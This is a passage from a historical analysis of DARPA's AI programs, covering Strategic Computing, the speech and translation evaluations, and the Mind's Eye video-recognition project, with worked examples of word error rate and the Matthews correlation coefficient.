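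The Navy's close involvement clearly helped. The task was probably also much easier, because reports on a ship's position, fuel and readiness reach a computer as words and numbers rather than as images it has to interpret. The system was valuable to the fleet but had no skill outside naval planning.

### Why machine intelligence did not arrive

Roland and Shiman conclude that Strategic Computing "failed for want of connection", meaning that its parts were never integrated into a system. Work on the applications started before work on the components they were supposed to use. MIT, for example, received its vision contract in August 1985, three months after the vehicle's first public run. Because Martin Marietta had to give demonstrations every few months with the press watching, it bought equipment off the shelf and avoided risky new software. Directors changed repeatedly, and the historians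 count at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme.

They also give a deeper reason. The Apollo program could plan its spacecraft in detail because the components existed or were within reach. Strategic Computing had to invent its components, and no schedule could guarantee that they would be ready at the same time or work together.

The deeper reason seems more important than the management problems, because DARPA ran something close to a test of it. Carnegie Mellon University had its own vehicle, a converted Chevrolet van called Navlab, which did not have to perform in the public demonstrations. The university built most of the software itself, so it had fewer problems integrating other people's work. Navlab kept improving for years, but in 1991 its researchers still said that no single vision system could handle every kind of road, let alone every outdoor scene. Better management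 might have improved the vehicle, but it would not have produced general vision.

Expert systems had a similar history. DARPA paid two small California companies, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, to build generic expert-system tools. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford professor whose book on the Fifth Generation had publicized the Japanese threat, had helped found both companies. The tools had some uses, including in building the Pilot's Associate, but neither could handle a new subject without extensive custom programming. Jack Schwartz, who took over DARPA's computing office in 1987, argued that expert systems relied on clever programming for each narrow subject and had revealed no general principle of intelligence. Lighthill had said much the same about chess programs fifteen years earlier. Frederick Hayes-Roth, who led Teknowledge's project, wrote in 1993 that the current technology had "no hope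 of producing a robust and general human-like intelligence".

The weakness of this explanation is that speech recognition and language understanding met or exceeded the plan's targets, so at least some AI research could be scheduled in the 1980s. DARPA could set useful targets where researchers had a method that improved with more data and computing, but it couldn't tell in advance which fields had one. Researchers had been particularly optimistic about vision, for example.

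### The case for the defense

Supporters of Strategic Computing can point to several benefits that did not depend on reaching the original goal, including better equipment. The program helped pay for MOSIS, a cheap chip-making service for researchers, and bought computers for university laboratories. The people running it were slow to see that ordinary workstations would replace Lisp machines, but they soon switched.

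DARPA also backed parallel computers when many engineers doubted they would ever be practical. It funded and bought machines such as the Connection Machine, which divided a problem among thousands of simple processors. Parallel computing did become practical, although the machines were hard to program and poorly suited to the step-by-step reasoning of 1980s AI. By the early 1990s DARPA had quietly changed its goal from machine intelligence to fast numerical computing.

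Strategic Computing deserves some credit for today's AI models, which train on huge numbers of processors working in parallel. The program trained people in parallel programming and showed that large parallel machines could work. But the chips that made modern neural networks practical came from companies making graphics hardware for video games, which had a large market of their own. Strategic Computing had also discounted neural networks, the kind of AI that turned out to suit parallel machines best.

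The most famous defense of Strategic Computing concerns DART, a program that helped American military planners schedule the movement of troops and supplies around the time of the 1991 Gulf War. A planner could change one assumption, such as the number of available aircraft, and quickly see whether the schedule still worked. Roland and Shiman report a claim that DART's contribution to the war justified everything Strategic Computing had spent on AI, but they give no accounting to support it. Even if the claim is true, it means only that the money was well spent from the Pentagon's point of view.

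### The Grand Challenges and Siri

DARPA returned to self-driving vehicles in the 2000s with prize contests. This time there was demand for the technology, because Congress had set a goal of making a third of the military's ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015. In March 2004 DARPA offered $1 million to any team whose vehicle could cross about 140 miles of the Mojave Desert. Carnegie Mellon's vehicle went farthest, a little over seven miles. In October 2005 five vehicles finished a 132-mile course, and Stanford's entry, Stanley, won the $2 million prize, averaging about 19 mph. The third contest, in 2007, required vehicles to obey traffic rules on mock city streets, and Carnegie Mellon won.

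The 2005 winner averaged only about half of the 60 km/h in the 1983 plan. The comparison is rough, because 60 km/h was meant to be a top speed, but it suggests that the plan was far ahead of the technology.

The best evidence that Strategic Computing contributed to the contests' success is the background of the people involved. William Whittaker, whose laboratory built Navlab, led Carnegie Mellon's teams in all three contests. Sebastian Thrun, who led Stanford's, had worked at Carnegie Mellon for years. After canceling Martin Marietta's vehicle work, DARPA had kept Carnegie Mellon's going through another program, so these groups had nearly two decades of experience that newcomers lacked. The 1985 vehicle had also used an early laser range finder, the kind of sensor the later vehicles relied on.

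There is less evidence that Stanley's software drew on Strategic Computing. Stanley used lasers to find safe ground just ahead, learned what that ground looked like to its camera, and then looked for similar ground farther away. This let it adjust to changes in light or road surface, which the fixed methods of the 1980s had handled poorly. It ran on ordinary Intel processors, without the special machines in DARPA's pyramid.

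Research in Germany also suggests what would have happened without the program. In 1987, when Martin Marietta's vehicle reached 20 km/h, Ernst Dickmanns's group in Munich drove a van at up to 96 km/h on an empty stretch of autobahn. An autobahn is much easier to follow than a patched Colorado road, and private industry didn't do this work either, since Dickmanns worked at a university of the German armed forces. But it shows that progress in self-driving did not depend on DARPA. Strategic Computing may have brought the desert vehicles forward by a few years through the people it trained. Without it, someone else would probably have built them before long.

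DARPA also returned to the idea of a software assistant. It had described the Pilot's Associate as a "personal associate" that would learn its owner's preferences and take over routine chores. In 2003 the agency began Personalized Assistant that Learns, a program aimed at office work. The program's largest project, CALO, cost about $150 million over five years and involved more than 20 universities and companies. SRI, the institute that had built Shakey, led CALO and then spun off a company to make an assistant for phones. The company released Siri in 2010, and Apple bought it within months.

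Siri drew directly on the 2003 program, since some of the same people worked on both. Strategic Computing contributed mostly indirectly, through the speech recognition research that DARPA funded in the 1980s. Siri's engineers prepared it for a limited set of jobs, such as booking a restaurant or finding a taxi, and it could do little else. It therefore did not need the generic expert system that Teknowledge and IntelliCorp had failed to build. Siri brought useful speech interfaces to millions of people without being much of an advance in general capability.

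### Committing too early

Experts still cite the Fifth Generation as a warning about state-led technology, but the two programs made somewhat different mistakes. Japan committed to one style of programming, and to machines designed around it, before anyone knew whether logical rules could capture enough knowledge to be useful. When ordinary processors caught up, the special machines had little advantage left. DARPA reduced its hardware risk by funding several rival designs, but it promised applications that needed vision and expert systems to succeed together and on time.

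This was risky. Roland and Shiman suggest that perhaps 85 percent of DARPA's attempts fail, which is reasonable for an agency that looks for long shots. But if two components each have an independent 15 percent chance of working, both will work only about 2 percent of the time. An agency can tolerate a high failure rate when its projects stand alone, because one success can make up for many failures. If the projects depend on one another, a single failure can keep the whole system from working.

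Stephen Squires, who ran the program's work on computer architecture, had a better method. He gave small sums to many ideas and larger sums only to those that had been shown to scale up, and he preferred to improve a system by changing one component at a time. This method would not have produced a thinking machine by 1993 either, and it would have been harder to persuade Congress to fund it without a specific vehicle or date to promise. But it would have allowed small grants for neural networks, which Carnegie Mellon's researchers later used to drive a successor to Navlab at 62 miles per hour.

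## DARPA's speech and language evaluations

Speech recognition met its targets under Strategic Computing partly because DARPA had changed how it judged such research. An earlier program, Speech Understanding Research, had arguably met its targets too, but people at DARPA disagreed about whether it had, and its funding ended.

### The Harpy system

Lawrence Roberts, the head of ARPA's computing office, started Speech Understanding Research in 1971 against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee. Roberts recalled that the committee's chairman, John Pierce of Bell Laboratories, thought making a computer understand speech was impossible. Roberts wanted a machine that could handle 10,000 English words spoken by anyone. His advisers, who included Licklider and Allen Newell, recommended 1,000 words, spoken in a quiet room by a limited number of people on a restricted subject. According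 to the National Research Council, Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years and intended to fund five more.

The system had to accept connected speech, without pauses between words, and get the meaning wrong (a "semantic error") less than 10 percent of the time. In *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*, Raj Reddy describes the series of systems that he and others at Carnegie Mellon built to meet this goal. Hearsay-I, demonstrated in 1972, had separate modules for sounds, grammar and subject matter, which posted their guesses to a shared "blackboard". If someone was dictating chess moves, for example, the system could reject a guess that made no sense on the current board. Over a range of tasks, it got 45 percent of words wrong.

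James Baker's 1974 Dragon system put all this knowledge into one network, in which every path was an allowed pronunciation of an allowed sentence. Dragon compared incoming speech with every path, which made it more accurate than Hearsay-I but 5 to 10 times slower. Harpy, finished in 1976, kept the network but at each step dropped every path that matched much worse than the best one. This method, called beam search, made Harpy about ten times faster than the target required. With a vocabulary of 1,011 words, Harpy got 3 percent of words wrong and had a semantic error rate of 5 percent. Reddy said the program fulfilled one of the few five-year predictions in AI to come true on time and within budget.

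But Harpy could recognize only certain sentences for requesting documents, and Alspector and Dietterich note that the training and test recordings came from the same five speakers. Hearsay-II, a sister system with the same vocabulary, had a semantic error rate of about 16 percent with Harpy's simple grammar and 26 percent with a more complex one. A target of "1,000 words" therefore left much of the task's difficulty unspecified.

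DARPA had not settled the details of the tests at the start, and some of its managers concluded that the program had failed. The agency refused to fund the second five years. Licklider later said that the project had met its main objectives but had not produced "a conspicuously good demonstrable device".

Private research continued without DARPA. Baker and his wife Janet, who had worked with him on speech at Carnegie Mellon, joined IBM in 1975 and wrote a program that took about an hour to decode one sentence. They founded Dragon Systems in 1982, kept it going partly on government contracts, and in 1997 released a dictation program with a 23,000-word vocabulary. Their careers are a good example of spillover from public funding. But IBM's continued research suggests that speech recognition would have advanced without DARPA, though probably more slowly.

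### Hidden tests and public scores

DARPA resumed large-scale funding for speech research in 1984. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, credit the program manager Charles Wayne with restarting the funding by emphasizing evaluation. They think no other sort of program could have won American funding at the time.

Pierce had complained that AI engineers built elaborate systems that did very little or failed in obscure ways, so that the work was "an experience, not an experiment". Liberman (2018), in *Language resources, intelligence, and community*, explains that DARPA designed its new programs to prevent this. The National Bureau of Standards, which later became the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), acted as the neutral judge. A typical program worked as follows:

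1. The organizers consulted researchers, then published a detailed definition of the task, along with the scoring software.
2. Every team received the same recordings and transcripts for training and practice.
3. NIST held back other recordings for the test. Teams ran their systems on these without seeing the correct answers.
4. NIST scored the results, and the teams met to explain their methods to one another.

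The program then repeated the test with new material, often every year. Hiding the test recordings mattered because a system can do well on familiar recordings by fitting their quirks. Reddy's figures for Hearsay-II, for example, came from about 100 sentences in its training data, which these rules would not have allowed.

The usual score was the word error rate. The scoring program lines up the system's output with a correct transcript and counts the substitutions (*S*), deletions (*D*) and insertions (*I*) needed to turn one into the other. It divides the total by the number of words in the correct transcript, *N*:

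word error rate = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*.

If a caller says "the nurse will call you back on Friday" and the system writes "the purse will call back on a Friday", the system has substituted "purse" for "nurse", deleted "you" and inserted "a". Three errors in eight spoken words give an error rate of 37.5 percent. All errors count equally, so inserting the harmless "a" raises the rate as much as replacing "nurse" with "purse".

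Some researchers disliked being told exactly what to do and then tested on it repeatedly. One compared it to being back in first grade. Skeptics who agreed with Pierce replied that you can't turn water into gasoline, whatever you measure. But Liberman reports that many groups joined without funding because they valued the data and the comparison with rivals. Participants included AT&T, Cambridge University and the French laboratory LIMSI.

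### Why the scores favored statistics

A speech recognizer has to find the words *W* that best explain a stretch of sound *A*. By Bayes' theorem, a basic rule of probability, the best choice is the *W* with the highest value of

*P*(*A* | *W*) × *P*(*W*).

Here *P*(*A* | *W*) is the probability that someone saying those words would make that sound, and *P*(*W*) is the probability that someone would say those words.

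Most teams came to use hidden Markov models to estimate *P*(*A* | *W*). *State of the Art in Continuous Speech Recognition*, a review from the 1990s, describes a typical version. The computer analyzes the speech 100 times a second and matches each slice to the nearest of 256 standard sound patterns. Each basic speech sound, such as the vowel in "whales", has a small model with three states, which correspond roughly to its beginning, middle and end. Each state has a probability of producing each of the 256 patterns, and a probability of continuing or moving to another state. When someone talks slowly, the model stays in a state for longer. The states are "hidden" because the computer observes only the sound patterns and must infer which states produced them.

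The computer looks for the sequence of states whose probabilities have the highest product, using a shortcut that avoids checking every sequence. It learns the probabilities from recordings, so nobody has to write rules for how people pronounce "whales".

This approach suited shared-task evaluation for several reasons. Speech is full of ambiguous evidence, and Liberman compares interpreting it to a gambling game in which a player who knows the odds does better than one who follows fixed rules. Statistical systems also improved with more data. Because scoring was automatic, a team could change its model, rerun the practice test and see at once whether the change had helped. Liberman says researchers who had objected to being tested twice a year began testing themselves every hour.

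DARPA's contests did not produce the basic method, the hidden Markov model. Leonard Baum and colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research center that works for the Pentagon, developed the theory in the late 1960s. Researchers there, at IBM and at Carnegie Mellon tried it on speech in the 1970s. Even Reddy's team was slow to see its potential. The team's Harpy system dropped Dragon's transition probabilities, and Reddy wrote that his later systems did not use the Markov model. AT&T and the contractor BBN also took up the method after a 1980 workshop on it.

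According to *State of the Art in Continuous Speech Recognition*, only a handful of organizations were using hidden Markov models when DARPA's new program started in 1984. Tests soon showed that these models beat the alternatives, and they spread to dozens of laboratories around the world. DARPA probably sped up this change by a few years. IBM and AT&T would have kept working on them anyway, but rival laboratories would have had less reason to believe results they could not compare with their own.

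### From n-grams to modern language models

To estimate *P*(*W*), recognizers used a language model, which gives the probability of a sequence of words. The simplest successful kind was the n-gram model, which predicts each word from the few words before it by counting how often they occur together. A trigram model uses the two previous words:

*P*(*w*₃ | *w*₁, *w*₂) = count(*w*₁ *w*₂ *w*₃) / count(*w*₁ *w*₂).

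If the training text contains "the nurse" 200 times, followed by "will" 30 times, the model gives "will" a probability of 15 percent after "the nurse". If it contains "the purse" 100 times, followed by "will" once, the probability after "the purse" is 1 percent. When the next word is "will", these probabilities favor "nurse", even if the two words sound almost the same on a bad phone line.

The model contains no facts about nurses, and it uses only the previous two words to predict the next one. A vocabulary of 20,000 words allows 8 trillion three-word sequences, most of which never appear in any collection of text, so researchers had to estimate their probabilities from shorter sequences.

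Today's large language models also learn by predicting the next word, or more exactly the next piece of a word, but they replace the table of counts with a neural network that can use thousands of earlier words. DARPA deserves only part of the credit for this approach. The National Research Council credits Frederick Jelinek's group at IBM with the main contributions to n-gram modeling for speech, during years when DARPA had stopped funding the field on a large scale. DARPA's contests gave dozens of laboratories a practical reason to build and improve language models.

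Public money also paid for shared corpora, collections of text and recordings that teams used for training and testing. DARPA supported the Linguistic Data Consortium at the University of Pennsylvania, which distributed many of them. One was the Penn Treebank, a set of sentences labeled with their grammatical structure. It became a standard test for language software after its release in 1993.

In the early 1990s DARPA also funded an IBM machine translation team that used statistics instead of grammar rules, and NIST began running regular translation tests in 2001. Translation is harder to score than speech because a sentence has many good translations. BLEU, a common automatic measure, compares the output with several human translations. Academic contests later added large numbers of human judges. Graham explains that these judges rate translations of newly collected texts in blind tests.

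In 2017 Google researchers introduced the transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's leading language models, and tested it on data from one of these academic translation contests. The contests gave them a quick and credible way to show that it worked. But Google invented the transformer itself and had plenty of its own translation data, so it would probably have learned that only slightly later without the contests.

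DARPA's evaluations contributed even less to other important steps. Companies paid for most of the computing that made language models large, and trained them mainly on text from the web, which is far larger than the consortium's collections. Contest systems typically did one task, but in 2019 Church and Hestness were already describing a shift to models such as Google's BERT and OpenAI's GPT-2, which developers train once at great expense and then adapt to many tasks. That shift increased general capability much more than lowering the word error rate by another point would have.

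Liberman and Wayne credit DARPA's method with producing the core technologies for processing human language, according to a summary of their article by AAAI, the main AI research society. Both have a stake in this claim, since Wayne ran the programs and Liberman works at the consortium the programs helped fund. The claim is much stronger for 1990s speech recognition than for 2020s language models.

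### Error rates and who reduced them

*State of the Art in Continuous Speech Recognition* reports that word error rates fell by a factor of more than five in about a decade. As systems improved, NIST moved on to harder material, first news broadcasts and then telephone conversations, where people mumble, interrupt each other and change their minds halfway through a sentence.

| Task | Year | Word error rate | Source of the result |
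|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast news | 1995 | 27% | Best result in a pilot test on one radio program |
| Broadcast news | 1997 | 16.2% | Best system in the NIST test |
| Broadcast news | 1998 | 13.5% | Best system in the NIST test |
| Telephone conversations | Early 2000s | 25–30% | Typical range in NIST tests |
| Telephone conversations | 2003 | 20.4% | Best system in the NIST test |
| Telephone conversations | 2004 | 16.1% | IBM, in a DARPA program, on the 2003 recordings |
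| Telephone conversations | 2016 | 5.9% | Microsoft |

*1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results* (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1998) gives the figures for 1997 and 1998, and Speech Technology's *What's New in Government-sponsored Speech Recognition Research* gives the range for the early 2000s. The test recordings usually changed from year to year, so small differences mean little. The fall from 20.4 to 16.1 percent is more reliable because it compares two systems on the same recordings. IBM's newer system used better methods and about ten times as much training data.

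DARPA's EARS program aimed to cut speech recognition errors fivefold in five years. Error rates started at 25 to 30 percent, so meeting the goal would have meant reaching 5 or 6 percent before 2010. DARPA-funded teams made large gains, but Microsoft reached that level only in 2016, using neural networks. DARPA's teams therefore achieved much of the reduction, and companies completed it about a decade behind DARPA's schedule. The two contributions can't be fully separated, because IBM took DARPA money and Microsoft tested its system on Switchboard, a collection of phone calls that the Linguistic Data Consortium distributes.

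Microsoft's system was about as accurate as professional transcribers on the same calls. Church and Hestness warn against concluding that such systems are as good as people. Two people may transcribe a mumbled word differently because they disagree about what was said, but computers also make mistakes that no person would. Church and Hestness also report a large gap between scores on standard tests and performance on the tasks that sponsors care about. Even among systems released between 2021 and 2025, accuracy on some minority English accents did not reliably improve from one generation to the next.

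### Did the scores narrow the field?

*Speech Recognition Technology*, a 1990s critique of the field, argued that small improvements would never bring machines up to human performance, and called for a revolution in thinking and more basic research. The National Research Council reported similar worries. DARPA's evaluations spread successful techniques quickly, but they may have reduced the range of approaches that researchers tried. Critics also thought DARPA was turning away from basic research.

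The best evidence on how researchers experienced this is *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues, 2023), which draws on interviews with 26 of them. Senior academics remembered DARPA's earlier open-ended grants as "patient money", from a time when researchers judged a program by whether it did something no machine had done before. One interviewee blamed the change on Anthony Tether, who became DARPA's director in 2001 and wanted metrics every year. Another complaint was that a typical paper now had to gain another 2 percent on some benchmark to be worth publishing.

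Other interviewees strongly disagreed. One said that comparing benchmark results had brought people together to exchange ideas, and others thought that measurement had helped the field give up methods that were elegant but didn't work well. The interviewers found many of their subjects through other subjects' recommendations, and some subjects were recalling events from decades earlier, so the study can't settle how much harm the contests did. Speech teams had been taking DARPA's tests for well over a decade before Tether arrived, so he can't have started the practice, though he may have extended it to grants that previously had no such tests.

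Church's experience is a good argument for the tests. When he was a student in the late 1970s, AI researchers promised more in each grant proposal than in the last, then declared the old problems solved. Before he published a 1988 paper on labeling words by part of speech, people told him that this and every other problem in grammar had been solved, but his audience was grateful for a program that actually worked. Public tests made such claims much harder to sustain. Yet Church and Hestness also worry that "mindless metrics" could replace the old "content-free debates", with researchers publishing better numbers and less insight into why their systems work.

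The most serious criticism of benchmark-driven funding, as far as human-level AI is concerned, is that it denied money to ideas that did not score well immediately. Some of the people Gururaja and colleagues interviewed said this had kept neural networks out of favor until 2011. If so, the contests may have delayed the method that later outperformed the ones that had been winning. As with ARPA's early grants, though, a shortage of computing power probably limited how much delay the funding could cause. And once neural networks began to win, the same public scores made them hard for doubters to ignore.

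## DARPA's Mind's Eye program for understanding video

In the speech contests, researchers had a narrow task and many years to get better at it. Mind's Eye, which DARPA announced in March 2010, required much more of them in much less time. The goal was to give machines "visual intelligence", a capability that "currently exists only in animals", according to AIA's *Mind's Eye Industry Day April 20, 2010* (2010), a notice from a machine-vision trade association. When UPI (2011) reported the contract awards the following January, DARPA's wording had changed to "only in humans".

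According to the announcement, computer vision had made steady progress in recognizing objects, the nouns in a description of a scene, and Mind's Eye would add the verbs. Software that labels a man, a woman and a bag in a picture also has to work out how the three moved in relation to one another before it can report that the woman gave the man the bag and that he didn't snatch it. DARPA also wanted the software to reason about what it had seen. Most of the published scores, however, measure recognition, which makes Mind's Eye a useful case for separating better perception from greater general capability.

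### What DARPA asked for

DARPA hired 12 research teams, including teams from Carnegie Mellon, MIT, Purdue, Berkeley, SRI (which had built Shakey) and TNO, a Dutch research institute, according to the press release in Robotic Magazine's *Mind's Eye Program*. Three more contractors were to put the resulting software into small ground robots with cameras, so that soldiers would not have to do the scouting.

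*Communications of the ACM* reported in 2011 that the first year's funding was about $5 million, or an average of $333,000 per contractor. DARPA planned $10 million for the second year and $16 million for the third. It later lowered the third-year figure to $13.4 million, according to DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2013). The three years together therefore cost about $28 million, less than 3 percent of what Strategic Computing had cost, even before adjusting for inflation.

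The program manager, James Donlon, complained that earlier research on recognizing actions had stuck to narrow problems and small improvements. He thought DARPA should pick problems that were "almost ridiculously difficult" and accept lower scores at first. He also told Airforce Technology that the methods had to "adapt to surprising new videos" from the start, including new settings and new ways of performing the same action. That is a sensible standard for judging the program, because a surveillance camera would seldom film the same event twice.

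DARPA set four tasks:

- **Recognition:** say which of 48 verbs apply to a video.
- **Description:** write a short account of what happens.
- **Gap-filling:** say what probably happened during a missing part of the video.
- **Anomaly detection:** pick out behavior that is unusual compared with the rest of the video.

Gap-filling requires the most reasoning, because the video doesn't show the answer. If a man walks behind a truck with a box and comes out without it, a person guesses that he put it down. The military association AFCEA described the goal more ambitiously, as machines that would anticipate events and imagine alternative futures.

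Much of the published work was about the easier tasks. Colorado State University's team, one of 12 in the program, says on its *Mind's Eye* page that it concentrated on recognition and description. TNO's main 2012 paper covers only recognition. The teams had good reason to start there, since software that can't tell whether a man is carrying a box has little chance of guessing where he left it. But this moved research toward the part of the program that most resembled ordinary computer vision.

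### The trouble with verbs

The 48 verbs ranged from "walk" and "touch" to "bury", "flee" and "snatch". DARPA paid a company to film actors performing each verb in ten ways. Each performance had 16 versions, which combined two camera angles, high or low contrast, normal or darkened video, and action in the center or at the edge of the picture. That makes 48 × 10 × 16 = 7,680 videos.

Some enactments were very loose interpretations of their verbs. In one for "fly", a person waved their arms wildly with a kite in one hand, and in another, an object flew into the scene and landed in a trash can.

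To score the software, DARPA needed to know which verbs people saw in each video. The Army Research Laboratory, the program's official customer, began with a small panel of viewers, as Fung, Sadler and Winkler (2013) describe in *Human Response Data Collection*. For each of 24 enactments, 16 people answered a yes-or-no question about each of the 48 verbs. On average, 89 percent recognized the verb the actors meant to show, though only 3 of the 16 recognized "flee." People also said yes to many other verbs, so the intended verb made up only about 13 percent of the yes answers.

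Fung and colleagues concluded that the verbs overlapped extensively. "Pick up", "lift" and "raise" mean nearly the same thing, anyone who chases is probably running, and nobody can bury a box without touching something, so the viewers were not being careless. DARPA later collected answers from a much larger group of online workers, using the panel's answers to catch careless or dishonest ones. Even so, software that reports "lift" for a video labeled "raise" may be right, whereas a word error in speech recognition is usually a plain mistake.

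### How CORTEX turned video into verbs

TNO's system, CORTEX, is a good example of how the teams worked. *Automatic human action recognition in a scene from visual inputs*, by Bouma, Hanckmann and colleagues, describes its stages. Suppose a video shows a man walking up to a woman in a parking lot and handing her an umbrella.

1. **Detection.** CORTEX compares each frame with the unmoving background to find whatever is in motion. It also runs detectors for people and cars on single frames, so it can find the woman even if she is standing still.
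2. **Tracking.** It links detections from one frame to the next by size and color, which gives a path for each person. It also measures posture and the movement of arms and legs.
3. **Filtering.** It merges or discards doubtful tracks until it has a short list of "entities", ideally one man and one woman.
4. **Event properties.** It converts the tracks into simple statements. Some concern one entity ("the man is moving fast"), some a pair ("the distance between them is decreasing"), and some the whole scene ("only one entity is present").
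5. **Verbs.** A classifier uses these properties to give each of the 48 verbs a probability. Any verb whose probability is above a threshold counts as present.

An early mistake affects everything after it. If the tracker loses the man behind a parked car, CORTEX may treat him as two people, neither of whom approached anyone. CORTEX may also miss the umbrella, because it did not always detect things that people were carrying. Without the umbrella, "give" looks much like two people meeting and moving their arms.

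TNO tried four classifiers for the last step. One used 73 handwritten rules, much like the expert systems of the 1980s. The most successful one compared a new video with every training video, then chose verbs based on what people had seen in the most similar ones. The other two did no better than a fixed guess that ignored the video, even though they tried to learn how events unfold over time, which sounds like the right way to learn verbs.

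### Measuring agreement

TNO's main measure was the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is useful when most answers are "no". For a verb such as "dig", let *TP* be the number of videos where both the software and the human labels say yes, and *TN* the number where both say no. *FP* counts the videos where only the software says yes, and *FN* those where only the labels do. Then

MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √[(*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)].

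A score of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than random guessing, and −1 means the software always gives the opposite answer.

Suppose people see digging in 50 out of 1,000 videos. Software that always answers "no" is right 95 percent of the time, though it is useless. Another system reports digging in 60 videos and is right about 30 of them. It has 30 true positives, 30 false positives, 20 false negatives and 920 true negatives, so it is also right 95 percent of the time. But its MCC is

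(30 × 920 − 30 × 20) / √(60 × 50 × 950 × 940) ≈ 0.52,

while the useless system gets 0 by convention.

### The 2012 result

On the whole test set, CORTEX's best classifier had an MCC of 0.473, compared with 0.482 for people. The fixed guess, which gave every video the same answers based on how often people had seen each verb in the training videos, scored 0.288. CORTEX therefore seemed to have closed nearly the whole gap between the fixed guess and human performance.

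However, exactly half of the test videos had also been in the training data. Bouma and colleagues were open about this and reported the scores separately:

| Test videos | Number | CORTEX's best classifier | Fixed guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2,588 | 0.473 | 0.288 |
| Also in the training data | 1,294 | 0.482 | 0.277 |
| New versions of familiar enactments | 383 | 0.389 | 0.325 |
| New enactments | 911 | 0.316 | 0.292 |

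CORTEX beat the fixed guess by only 0.024 on new enactments, compared with 0.185 on the full test set. The classifier's design explains much of the difference. It looked for similar videos in the training data, so when it was tested on a video it had already seen, it could find that same video and copy the human labels.

The paper also uses the F-measure, which is high only if the software finds most of the labeled verbs and reports few wrong ones. This score fell too, from 0.648 on familiar videos to 0.434 on new enactments, where the fixed guess scored 0.404. The handwritten rules did about as well as the best classifier on new enactments, with an MCC of 0.315. The rules were not overfitted to the training videos, but they captured little about the verbs.

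The human score of 0.482 measures how closely one online worker's answers match the average of several workers' answers. It therefore mostly reflects how much people disagree about overlapping verbs, and does not mean they misunderstood half of what they saw. It also comes only from videos in the training data, so there is no human score for new enactments. But people had no training videos to remember, and there is no obvious reason they would have found the new enactments harder.

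The fixed guess ignores the video, so its score may seem surprisingly high. It scores well because TNO calculated the 2012 scores across all the verbs at once, which rewards software for choosing verbs people see constantly, such as "move", over ones they hardly ever see, such as "bury". If one calculates the MCC separately for each verb and then takes the average, the fixed guess gets 0.

In February 2012, DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2012) listed "recognition performance comparable to humans" on more than 8,000 videos among the program's accomplishments. DARPA had 12 teams and may have been referring to a system other than CORTEX. But if CORTEX's overall score is typical of the evidence, the claim was true only in a sense that would mislead most readers, because the Army wanted a camera that could recognize events it had not yet filmed.

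### Better scores and longer videos

A year later TNO had a much better system. *Recognition and localization of relevant human behavior in videos* (Bouma, Burghouts and colleagues, 2013) switched to the average MCC per verb and recalculated the old system's score as 0.11. The new system scored 0.37. Because of the switch, these scores can't be compared with the 0.473 or 0.316 from 2012.

The new version relied less on tracks and more on small patches of motion. It looked for points where the picture changed sharply in both space and time, such as a swinging elbow, and described the motion around each point with 162 numbers. It then counted how often each type of motion occurred in the video and used the counts to score each verb. A second step compared the verbs' scores with one another, since a video that contains chasing probably contains running.

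This seems to have been real progress, because the 2013 test used 400 new enactments, although 0.37 is still far below 1. Some of the gain may have come from extra training data, because the team had added the earlier test videos to its training set.

DARPA also made the second year's videos more realistic. The teams received surveillance-style recordings of up to 17 minutes, in which several people did different things at once, instead of clips of less than half a minute. TNO tested its system on four recordings of about ten minutes each. The table gives the share of labeled events that the system found under different rules for what had to match and how closely.

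| What had to match | Close match | Rough match |
|---|---|---|
| Place, time and verb | 3% | 43% |
| Time and verb | 31% | 63% |
| Place and time | 10% | 94% |

People typically scored more than 50 percent when the match had to be close. When a rough match was enough, the system could usually tell that something was happening and where, but it gave the right verb for fewer than half of the events.

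These percentages also don't count false alarms. A system that reported hundreds of events would find more of the real ones but would be exhausting to use. Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union told Communications of the ACM in 2011 that false alarms from such cameras could harm people as much as accurate reports.

### Twenty-two verbs, 118 words

Some results from the program look much better than TNO's. *Large-Scale Automatic Labeling of Video Events with Verbs Based on Event-Participant Interaction* (Barbu, Bridge and colleagues, 2012) reports that a team led by Purdue University sorted short videos into 22 verbs with more than 70 percent accuracy. The team's software drew a rectangle around each of the one or two main participants and used only the rectangles' movements. For "pick up", for example, one rectangle moves toward another that is still, and then the two move off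 together.

The result supports an old idea in linguistics, that many verbs describe patterns of movement regardless of the objects involved. But the task was easier than TNO's, because each video had only one correct verb, the one the actors had meant to show. Random guessing would be right 4.5 percent of the time. A better baseline is always answering "approach", which would be right for 584 of the 2,584 videos, or 23 percent.

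The same group then tried to generate whole sentences in *Video In Sentences Out* (Barbu, Bridge and colleagues, 2012). The group trained hidden Markov models, the statistical method that had won DARPA's speech contests, for each verb. After choosing a verb, the software identified which participant was acting and which was being acted on, then filled in a template with nouns, adjectives and adverbs from a vocabulary of 118 words. One of its better sentences was "The upright person hit the big ball."

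DARPA had paid for an early version of video captioning, but its captions were usually wrong. Human judges checked three computer-generated sentences for each of 749 videos. They judged 27 percent of the sentences to be true, and only 8 percent to describe something important in the video. For about half the videos, at least one of the three sentences was true.

### Software against brain scans

The harshest assessment of the field came from people the program had funded. In *Seeing is Worse than Believing* (Barbu, Barrett and colleagues, 2014), they trained and tested seven leading methods for recognizing actions on 169 Mind's Eye clips, each 2.5 seconds long. The clips showed just six actions (carry, dig, hold, pick up, put down and walk), and the researchers chose clips on which human labelers had agreed unusually well. Accuracy ranged from 31 to 52 percent, compared with 17 percent for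 random guessing.

Eight people also watched the clips while an MRI scanner recorded changes in blood flow in their brains. The researchers told them the six verbs beforehand and asked them to think about which one each clip showed. A simple classifier, trained on other scans of the same person, predicted the verb from each scan. It was right 70 percent of the time, so the researchers claimed that reading people's minds with these scans worked better than computer vision.

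The brain-scan classifier had an easier task than the vision software. The viewers' brains had already recognized the action in each video, so the classifier only had to detect which of six verbs they were thinking about. When trained on other people's scans, it was right just 35 percent of the time, no better than most of the vision software. The software also had little training data, at most 56 examples per verb.

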